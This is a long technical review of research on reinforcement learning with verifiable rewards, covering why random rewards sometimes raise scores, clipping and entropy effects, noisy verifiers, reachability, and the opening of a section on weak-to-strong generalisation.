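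A pull back towards the starting point does not by itself favour likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* treats the net direction as a separate assumption, but a simplified example shows how one can arise. Suppose a model begins its answer with Python 65% of the time and with prose 35%. If earlier updates have by chance lowered prose to 25%, the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 0.71. Clipping then leaves an average push towards prose, which on the log-odds is ½ × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.094. If they have instead raised prose to 45%, its ratio is 1.29, and the average push towards Python is ½ × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.124. Python's ratio stays within the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 in both cases. Clipping therefore pushes back harder against a chance move away from Python than against an equal move towards it, and over many batches Python should gain.

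But clipping works on single tokens, given the text before them. Once the model has started an answer in prose, clipping also favours the likely next words of that prose. The explanation holds only if the competition between code and prose at the few points where the model commits to one of them matters more than everything that happens later in the answer.

### Algorithms with and without the bias

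Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. With such rewards, an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave performance unchanged on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with RLoo, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLoo subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and follows the plain gradient. REBEL fits differences in the model's log-probabilities to differences in reward, which approximates a related gradient method. GRPO takes its clipping from PPO, an older algorithm.

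With RLoo and REBEL, random rewards left performance flat, and only correct rewards improved it. Random rewards changed performance considerably with PPO and GRPO, but GRPO improved the model under one random seed and made it worse under another.

They then ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which the learner repeatedly picks one of two options. Both options were equally good on average. The plain policy gradient favoured neither, while GRPO favoured whichever option had been more likely at the start. This is the same direction as in the Python example, and the toy problem has no contamination or chat template that could have affected the result.

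Oertell and colleagues blame clipping and normalisation together. Normalisation is an unlikely cause, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps the average advantage at zero when the rewards are coin flips. Their language-model results are weaker evidence than their bandit results, because a bias towards likely behaviour should push most runs in the same direction, and their runs went in both directions. Their settings also differed from those of Shao and colleagues, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, a smaller batch and a learning rate one-fifth as high.

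### What clipping does to entropy

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is low when the model nearly always makes the same choice. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) derived how the two clipping limits affect entropy. Under random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has no first-order effect on entropy, so any first-order change comes from the clipping terms. The upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

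Park and colleagues' result depends on the peaked distributions of pretrained models. Before training, a small Qwen model gave one token at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions. If a leading token falls from 95% to 93%, its ratio of new to old probability is 0.98, well inside the clipping range, but the combined probability of the alternatives rises from 5% to 7%, a ratio of 1.4. The upper limit therefore acts mostly on rare tokens, and limiting their increases makes the model more predictable. When Park and colleagues used a randomly initialised model, whose distribution is nearly flat, entropy stayed roughly constant.

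With both clipping limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell. To check this with a real optimiser, the researchers copied a model after its first update, along with the optimiser's state and the training batch, and changed only the clipping in the second update. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005. These directions agreed with the theory, although the comparison used correct rewards rather than random ones.

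In experiments, random rewards lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, making their outputs more predictable. But Shao and colleagues saw large gains only in some Qwen models, so becoming more predictable can't be enough to improve a model. It helps only if the model's most probable behaviour is better than its average behaviour.

### Gains without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues argue that clipping did not cause the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, using most of Shao and colleagues' settings but a prompt that told the model to put its answer in a box. Clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, and never on more than 0.2%. Runs without clipping often improved on MATH-500, and some runs with clipping got worse. When they tightened the clipping threshold to 0.15 and 0.1, some runs still failed, and the successful ones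 again ended near 70%.

This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that random rewards gave no average gain without clipping. The different prompt and the small number of runs may explain some of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues calculate that even if all eight runs of a method fail, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends to about 37%. The final score of about 70% is also close to what the untrained model reached without a chat template, so in the successful runs the model may again have recovered from an unsuitable prompt rather than improved at mathematics.

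Chen and colleagues agree that clipping lowers entropy. They found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, and that the model could improve in either case. They explain the rise with a second-order calculation like the one at the start of this section. For a model with two options, a random update without clipping raises expected entropy if one option has a probability above 0.824, and lowers it if the options are closer to even. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions, and for 358 of them the model's distribution was uneven enough for entropy to rise.

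Random rewards also improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and its performance collapsed. With clipping, it improved by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, even though its entropy fell. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily early in training on the same problems.

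So random rewards can raise scores outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. It is less clear whether they can do so without contamination. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that the base and teacher models of the distilled Llama both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they describe the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated. Scores may also have risen because the models learned to finish within the 8,192-token limit, since reasoning models write long solutions.

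Even so, some runs improve with clipping switched off, which is direct evidence that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. Mao and colleagues found the same with OLMo 2. In one set of 55 runs, some with random rewards, they logged no tokens outside the clip range, yet some runs improved. Clipping could still make gains more frequent or more stable.

### Whether a small bias can matter

Chen and colleagues also compare the size of the unclipped part of GRPO's objective with the size of the correction that the upper limit makes to it. They calculate that, under the Qwen settings, the unclipped part is at least 17.15 times as large as the correction, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

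This comparison uses average absolute sizes, which ignore direction. The unclipped part is much larger than the clipping part, but under random rewards it averages zero, and the clipping part need not. If a point on a line moves 17 units left or right at random with each update, and also 1 unit to the right every time, then after N updates the random moves have typically taken it about 17√N units from the start, and the steady moves N units to the right. The two distances are equal after 17² = 289 updates, and after that the steady one is larger.

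Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps of eight updates each. Clipping can't act on the first update in each step, so the steady part would build up over the other 2,100. The steady part would therefore move the point 2,100 units, compared with about 833 for the random part, so the drift would be clear even with a ratio of 17.

The example doesn't prove that clipping steadily pushes the model in one direction. The ratio of 17 is a lower bound, and if the ratio were 170, the steady part would need almost 29,000 updates to catch up with the random part. The clipping term may also change direction as the model changes, so that its effects partly cancel out. To settle the question, we would need to measure how far clipping moves the model in a consistent direction, such as towards using Python.

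The bound assumes that no token ever has a probability below one in a million, which is doubtful. If one token out of 100,000 has 99% of the probability, the others average one in ten million. With that value as π, the smallest allowed probability, the term 1 − η² / (8π²) falls from 0.97 to about −2.1. The bound is then uninformative, because a ratio of sizes can't be negative anyway. The experiments without clipping are much better evidence for Chen and colleagues' position than this calculation.

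### Why stronger models might benefit

Chen and colleagues offer their own account of who benefits, which they call reward misalignment. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a question are correct. If the verifier works, the rewards of the correct rollouts, each measured from the group average, add up to n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this total in two ways, by rewarding f of the wrong rollouts and by failing to reward g of the correct ones. The damage is the difference between the ideal total and the actual one, and it simplifies to

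Δ = f · n/G + g · (G − n)/G

On average a coin rewards half of the wrong rollouts and misses half of the correct ones, so f averages (G − n)/2 and g averages n/2. The expected damage is therefore n(G − n)/G, and its variance is a quarter of that. For groups of 16:

| Correct rollouts | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.87 |

The formula for expected damage is symmetric about G/2. With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is the same for 4 correct rollouts as for 12, and as low for 1 as for 15. Chen and colleagues interpret the formula as showing that damage is lower for stronger models, but this holds only from 8 correct rollouts upwards. If low damage caused the gains, very weak models should gain as much as very strong ones.

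The expected damage also equals the ideal total exactly. With 12 correct rollouts, both are 3, so the net is 0. On average, random rewards give correct answers no net support at any level of ability. A strong model loses less only because it would have learned less from correct rewards on that question. This damage analysis can explain smaller losses relative to correct rewards, and smoother training curves when n is far from G/2, but not a gain over the starting score.

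A further theorem is meant to break the symmetry. It shows that when most rollouts are correct, more of the damage comes from cases where missed correct rollouts outnumber rewarded wrong ones than from the opposite cases. This is true, but mainly because there are more correct rollouts to miss. With 12 correct, the coin on average rewards 2 wrong rollouts, which do 0.75 damage each, and misses 6 correct ones, which do 0.25 each. Both kinds of mistake therefore do 1.5 damage in total, and the formula for Δ makes their average damage equal for every n. The pattern in the experiments may still be real, since the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little while the distilled Llama gained a lot, but these models also differ in their training, so ability may not be the cause.

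### The threshold for a noisy verifier

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a noisy verifier should help at all. They measure its quality by

J = TPR − FPR

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of correct answers that it rewards, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that it rewards. If p is the model's probability of a wrong answer to a question, GRPO without clipping changes it on average at the rate

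dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Every other factor is positive when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. Below zero, they take over. At exactly zero, p has no tendency to change, whatever the learning rate.

The theory gives these values for the rewards in the earlier experiments:

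| Reward | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Format, before training | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Coin flip with any probability q | q | q | 0 |
| Incorrect label | 0 | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The format row is a rough estimate from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of its answers on MATH-500, 50.6% counted as wrong, and 29.5% were wrong but readable. If the format reward accepts every readable answer, it rewards 29.5 / 50.6 = 58% of the wrong ones, so at first it helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Once every answer has the right format, the false-positive rate is 1 and J falls to zero, so the reward no longer provides a training signal.

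Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and adding artificial errors to the verifier. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. They also predict that when J is above zero, noise affects how fast the model learns but not the level it eventually reaches. For example, if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, the error rate late in training falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

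This prediction applies to mistakes that occur at random in each rollout. A wrong label is wrong every time its question comes up, so J is negative for that question even if the dataset's average is well above zero. That may be why Zhu and Kang found lasting damage when only some of the labels were wrong. The theory also treats each question separately, so it leaves out how learning to finish and present an answer on one question can help on all the others. It predicts that incorrect labels will make a model worse, but in Zhu and Kang's experiments they still slightly raised the average score for single attempts.

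The theory predicts no systematic change from coin-flip rewards. Its basic equation omits clipping, so this prediction doesn't refute the clipping account. Any consistent gain from coin-flip rewards has to come from something outside the equation, such as clipping, second-order effects, the optimiser or transfer between questions.

### What remains unexplained

Clipping plausibly explains why random rewards push a model towards what it already does, and the bandit experiment supports this explanation. It doesn't explain why runs without clipping improved. Some of them could have improved by chance, because individual updates are large even though their average is zero. But chance alone should make about as many runs worse as better, unless the starting point is unusually easy to improve on.

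The chat template, a poor starting prompt, may have provided such a starting point. It lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score so much that many small parameter changes might make the model less sensitive to the template, while few would make it much worse. A random walk would then tend to raise the score. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require comparing many random-reward runs from good and bad prompts.

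Reporting only selected runs can also make noise look like a gain. Mao and colleagues prove that picking one of eight finished runs by its test score reveals at most three bits of information about the correct answers. But one bit can be enough to tell an excellent run from a useless one, so the average over all runs is a fairer measure than the best run.

None of these explanations predicts which models will gain from random rewards. Random rewards lowered entropy in Llama and OLMo models as well as in Qwen, and they are drawn the same way for every model. When Mao and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo 2 identical rollouts with identical random rewards, one improved much more than the other.

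## What the model and its prompts must already contain

Mao and colleagues wanted to separate the model that writes the rollouts from the model that learns from them. They used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo 2. One was the last from pretraining, saved after 3.9 trillion tokens, and the other was the first from mid-training, saved 5 billion tokens later. Each checkpoint answered 500 arithmetic word problems four times, and the researchers then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers. For a given set, both learners received the same text and the same coin flips. The researchers repeated this 16 times with new answers and coin flips, and tested the models on 200 other problems from the same templates.

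| Author of the rollouts | Learner | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

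Neither Chen and colleagues' misalignment account nor clipping can explain the difference between the learners. The coin rewarded exactly the same wrong answers for both, and these updates had no clipping, so something in the learner itself must matter.

Mid-training clearly made the model's score easier to change, but the evidence that it made the score improve more is weaker than the averages suggest. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one, on the size of the change in either direction, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. With the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts, the mid-training learner's score changed by 13.6 points on average and the pretraining learner's by 1.8.

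The comparison also depends on how the scoring program reads an answer. Some models answer the question and then write another question of their own, and the main scoring rule could take a number from that extra text. Under a second rule, which ignores everything after a new "Question:", the pretraining model starts at 41.5% and the mid-training model at 14.5%. After training with random rewards, the mid-training model averages 38.4% or 39.3%, depending on which model wrote the rollouts, while the pretraining model falls to 28.8% or 21.2%. Random rewards therefore raised the mid-training model roughly to the pretraining model's starting score.

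That looks more like recovering an ability than gaining one. Before training, 93.5% of the mid-training checkpoint's answers contained a marker for the final answer, and afterwards about half did. One conjecture is that mid-training had taught the model to go straight to a marked answer, and that random updates sometimes broke this habit. Mao and colleagues warn that neither scoring rule separates mathematical ability from how answers are presented.

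### The instruction in the prompt

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the training prompts but always started from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%. In one condition, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, along with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". In another, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They always tested the model on real problems with the instruction included.

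| Training input | Runs | Mean final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Real problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Questions on other subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

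Large gains appeared only when the prompt kept the instruction, but so did nearly all the damage. With random tokens and the instruction, the average score fell by three points. Scores clearly changed much more with the instruction (by 12.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 without it), but the difference in large gains could be chance, since there were only four in 32 runs with the instruction and none without it.

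The argument that a maths question already contains its answer can't fully explain these results. A string of random tokens contains no question to answer, yet training on such strings produced gains about as often as training on real problems. The successful runs on random tokens therefore didn't improve by working out the training questions.

Mao and colleagues think the instruction brings out task-related behaviour that random updates can strengthen. A simpler possibility is that changes to what the model writes after the instruction carry over to the test because the test prompts contain the same instruction, while changes to what it writes after gibberish mostly don't. The trained parameters changed by about the same amount in both conditions, which fits this explanation. A test with a differently worded instruction would help to decide between the two explanations. The random-only prompts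 also excluded digits and words such as "math", so the instruction wasn't the only difference between the conditions.

The pattern was similar in two other models, with eight runs per condition. With the instruction, four runs of Qwen2.5-7B gained more than ten points, and the average rose from 44.3% to 50.8%. One run of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.5% to 64%, but three collapsed and the average fell to 16.6%. Without the instruction, no run of either model gained more than ten points.

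### Reachability and the proof behind it

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far, and how readily, a model can improve from its current state under stated limits on the training. They define it as

Reach(θ₀) = max over A of E[J(A(θ₀))]

where θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, A is any training procedure within the allowed set and budget, J is the test score, and E averages over the randomness in training. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since no single procedure may attain it.) Reachability is therefore the best average score that an allowed procedure can produce, which may be far below the best score of a single run.

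Training with random rewards never uses correct answers, so its average gain is a lower bound on how much the model can improve without being told what is correct. Random rewards are therefore useful for measuring what a model already knows. Researchers also measure this by training a classifier on labelled examples, but the classifier may have learned the task from the labels.

The proof that random rewards don't tell a model which answers are correct compares two imaginary copies of a training run. Both start from the same checkpoint, see the same questions in the same order, and use the same random numbers to sample answers and to toss the coins that set the rewards. The first copy has a correct verifier, and the second has one that reverses every verdict. Neither verifier affects the training, so at the first step the copies write the same answers, receive the same rewards and make the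 same update. They therefore start the second step identical, and the same argument applies to every later step. Both copies end as the same model, so that model can't have learned anything from the verifier. It can still have learned from its prompts and its own answers, so the proof doesn't show that the complete ability was there before training.

The guarantee doesn't cover picking the best run by its test score, because that choice depends on the correct answers even though the training didn't. In the thought experiment, training with eight seeds (starting values for the random numbers) would give both copies the same eight models, but the reversed verifier would rank them in the opposite order.

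Mao and colleagues' main charts show the best run at each checkpoint, which can differ greatly from the average. At the last mid-training checkpoint, the best of eight runs on real problems ended at 23.5%, three points above the start, while the average was 13.8%, almost seven points below it. Picking the best run relies on correct answers, which may also have influenced the training setup earlier, since a preliminary sweep of 1,224 runs informed the choice of learning rate.

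### Three stages of training response

To see when models become able to improve in these ways, Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo 2 checkpoints on the arithmetic problems, with four runs on correct rewards and eight on random rewards from each. They describe three stages, which these checkpoints illustrate:

| Stage | Checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
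|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 |

Further pretraining can make a model much better at learning arithmetic from rewards without raising its test score. The model scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining. Training on correct rewards then raised the earlier checkpoint's score to 5.3% on average and the later one's to 31.1%.

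Results are much less stable in the third stage. At the first mid-training checkpoint, four of the eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The mean gain at each of the twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three. The average across all twelve was about 3.7 points, slightly less than the gain at the end of pretraining.

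Mid-training changed the spread of results. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or more, compared with 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints. Another 20 of those 96 reached 50% but later fell below it. Random rewards can also undo learning from correct ones. In a separate test, Mao and colleagues gave five runs correct rewards for 50 steps and random rewards after that. Two reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%.

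These gains also depend on where the answer is allowed to appear. All 15 successful runs scored below 50% when the answer had to be on the separate line that the prompt specifies, and 11 of them scored zero. One highly accurate model did the arithmetic correctly but no longer followed this instruction, ending instead with a sentence such as "Victor gets 84 - 24 = $60 in change."

Mao and colleagues report similar stages on other tasks, though their charts again show the best runs. In one task, the model is given invented facts about people and cities and must answer questions such as where someone's teacher lives. The best random-reward run scored 81%, but the average fell below the starting score at all four mid-training checkpoints, by between 7 and 37 points. The evidence is stronger for a later model, OLMo 3, on arithmetic. Near the end of its mid-training, four of eight random-reward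 runs gained more than ten points, and the average rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. SmolLM2, a smaller model, improved substantially with correct rewards at its last checkpoint, but did not do so with random rewards at any checkpoint.

The change may have come from OLMo 2's mid-training data, which included worked problems of the same general kind as the test, among them the training questions from GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. The test problems were new, so the model can't have memorised their answers, but it had recently been trained on the method for solving them. The learning rate and the rest of the data changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show that the worked problems were responsible.

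### How likely the behaviour is at the start

Clay and colleagues tested the coverage principle, which holds that pretraining makes later training possible by giving good answers a non-negligible probability. For the film quotation experiment, they made two extra versions of each model, one fine-tuned to make the quotation more likely and the other to make it less likely. They then trained all the versions, rewarding them only for producing the quotation.

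| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The newest and largest unmodified model never produced the quotation, so it never received a reward and failed. If each rollout has a 0.31% chance of success, a group of eight contains a success only about 2% of the time.

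Dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, can help with this. Clay and colleagues also rewarded text for closeness to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to match it. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% with this reward, compared with 10.0% under the all-or-nothing reward. But the models that started at 0.00% stayed there, so partial credit lowered the threshold but did not remove it.

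They found a similar effect on a competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right about 4% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%. Training with a dense reward, in which another model gave credit for five intermediate steps, raised it to 92.2%.

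The suppressed version never gave the right answer, although its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. That is the reward for answering 118, so the model may have learned everything except the final subtraction.

Clay and colleagues conclude that the limits of RLVR come from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The competition result is narrow evidence for this, because the model was trained and tested on the same problem, with a reward built around that problem's solution. The behaviours that were successfully taught were also already within the model's reach by the usual pass@k measure. A model that is right 4% of the time has about a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 tries, and one that is right 0.48% of the time has about a 71% chance in 256.

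### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

Clay and colleagues also tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the range of prompts. They drew each reward at random from between 0 and 1 instead of tossing coins. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 100 maths problems, its maths scores rose, as in Shao and colleagues' experiments. When it trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations with chatbots, it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC problems. Its policy entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

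Random rewards damaged OLMo 3 with both kinds of prompt. When the fine-tuned version was trained on 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and instruction following, its scores for maths, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed at around step 400, as its entropy rose sharply. When the training prompts were 100 maths problems, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly confined to maths. The GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge fell from 65% to 62% and instruction following from 79% to 77%.

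Their explanation is that narrow training strengthens what the model already tends to do, which helps if the model is usually right. This is hard to reconcile with the OLMo 3 result. OLMo 3 solves 86% of the problems, which should make it an ideal candidate for narrow training, so high accuracy is evidently not enough. The number of prompts also differed a hundredfold between the conditions, so repetition may explain some of the effect they attribute to breadth.

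### Familiar tasks without contamination

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mirage or Method?* that weak signals work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test questions. They call this existing ability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k. To separate it from contamination, they included logic puzzles from KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. On the Operation puzzles, both of their models had a high pass@k, but neither could complete a single truncated puzzle word for word. They trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

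| Model and test | Alignment | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Strong, possible contamination | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 31.5% |
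| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | Weak | 45.2% | 62.7% | 32.7% | 44.4% |

The Operation results are good evidence that a model can score higher after training on random rewards without contamination, but weaker evidence that its reasoning improves. Llama gained almost exactly as much from the format reward as from random rewards, so it may only have learned to format its answers correctly. Qwen gained much more from random rewards than from the format reward. But the table has only one score for each condition, and Mao and colleagues' runs show that random-reward results can vary widely between seeds.

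Wu and colleagues found the same dependence with other minimal signals. Training Qwen on a single maths problem raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to between 58.7% and 65.2%. On SynLogic, a harder set of puzzles, Qwen started at 1.5% and stayed close to that after training on a single logic puzzle, while a full training set took it to 42.6%. Training only to make wrong answers less probable worked almost as well as ordinary training on maths problems, but didn't work at all on SynLogic. This makes sense if the signal only has to shift the model towards something it can already do. Making a wrong answer less probable makes the model's other answers more probable, which does little good if most of those are wrong too.

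### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Correct rewards may also depend heavily on what the model can already do, as random rewards do. Yue and colleagues' pass@k results suggested that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, and several later papers support this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that a model can stop solving problems that its base version sometimes solved, even while its single-attempt score improves. That evidence comes from one model family and two maths benchmarks.

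*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary reinforcement learning can't teach a model to produce outputs that start with zero probability. A language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* points out that a model may never produce a correct rollout for the problems that most need new reasoning.

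The clearest evidence that RLVR can go further comes from models whose entire training is known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. On problems in the original range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on problems harder than any in pretraining. It rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed.

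Zhang and colleagues also measured how much pretraining data from a new setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill there. They pretrained models on problems of all lengths in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, and added a varying share of two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. When that share was 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning didn't transfer the skill to the second setting. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. The models were tiny and trained only on synthetic arithmetic, so the 1% threshold may not apply to ordinary language models.

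*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR can also produce new abilities. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while other problems stopped being solvable. When the updates came only from problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Updates from easier problems tended to lower pass@256.

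This removes much of the apparent contradiction. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems within 256 tries. If training teaches it to solve five more but makes it lose the ability to solve eight others, pass@256 falls to 77%, which looks like pure sharpening despite the five gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a reason for such losses. In its experiments, RLVR left the model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improved performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems extended what the model could solve but also made it forget easier ones. On unfamiliar tasks, where there was little forgetting, pass@k could rise.

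The evidence now suggests that RLVR can add abilities when the training problems are just beyond the model's reach and the model already has the necessary skills. On familiar problems, it mainly makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already find. We don't yet know whether random rewards can add abilities, because Mao and colleagues left their effect on pass@k to future work. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether their best runs solved anything the starting model couldn't have solved in enough tries.

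## Strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often performs better than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. If it copied the labels perfectly, it would only match the weaker model.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were interested in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since they couldn't study such systems yet, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable system.

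### The original experiment

For each task, they first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels from half of the data. This weak teacher then labelled the other half, and they fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on its labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

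PGR = (student − teacher) / (large model trained on correct labels − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In a side experiment with images, the teacher was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and the student was a newer model pretrained only on unlabelled images. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The student scored 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. A larger student scored 64.2% with AlexNet's labels but 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was only about 42%.

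The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. Almost every student outperformed its teacher, but by very different amounts:

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
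| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets but less of it in chess. Some chess students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A chain of teachers, in which a small model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one, helped in chess. It made little difference on the language datasets and none in reward modelling. The reward modelling result is discouraging because developers use reward models to train chatbots, which makes this task the closest of the three to real human supervision.

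The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. But finding that point requires correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

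### Training the student to trust itself

To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, h)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. Here f is the student's probability for "yes", w is the teacher's, and h is f rounded to 0 or 1. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, using this loss is the same as training on the mixed target (1 − α)w + αh.

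Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pushes the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pushes the student slightly up.

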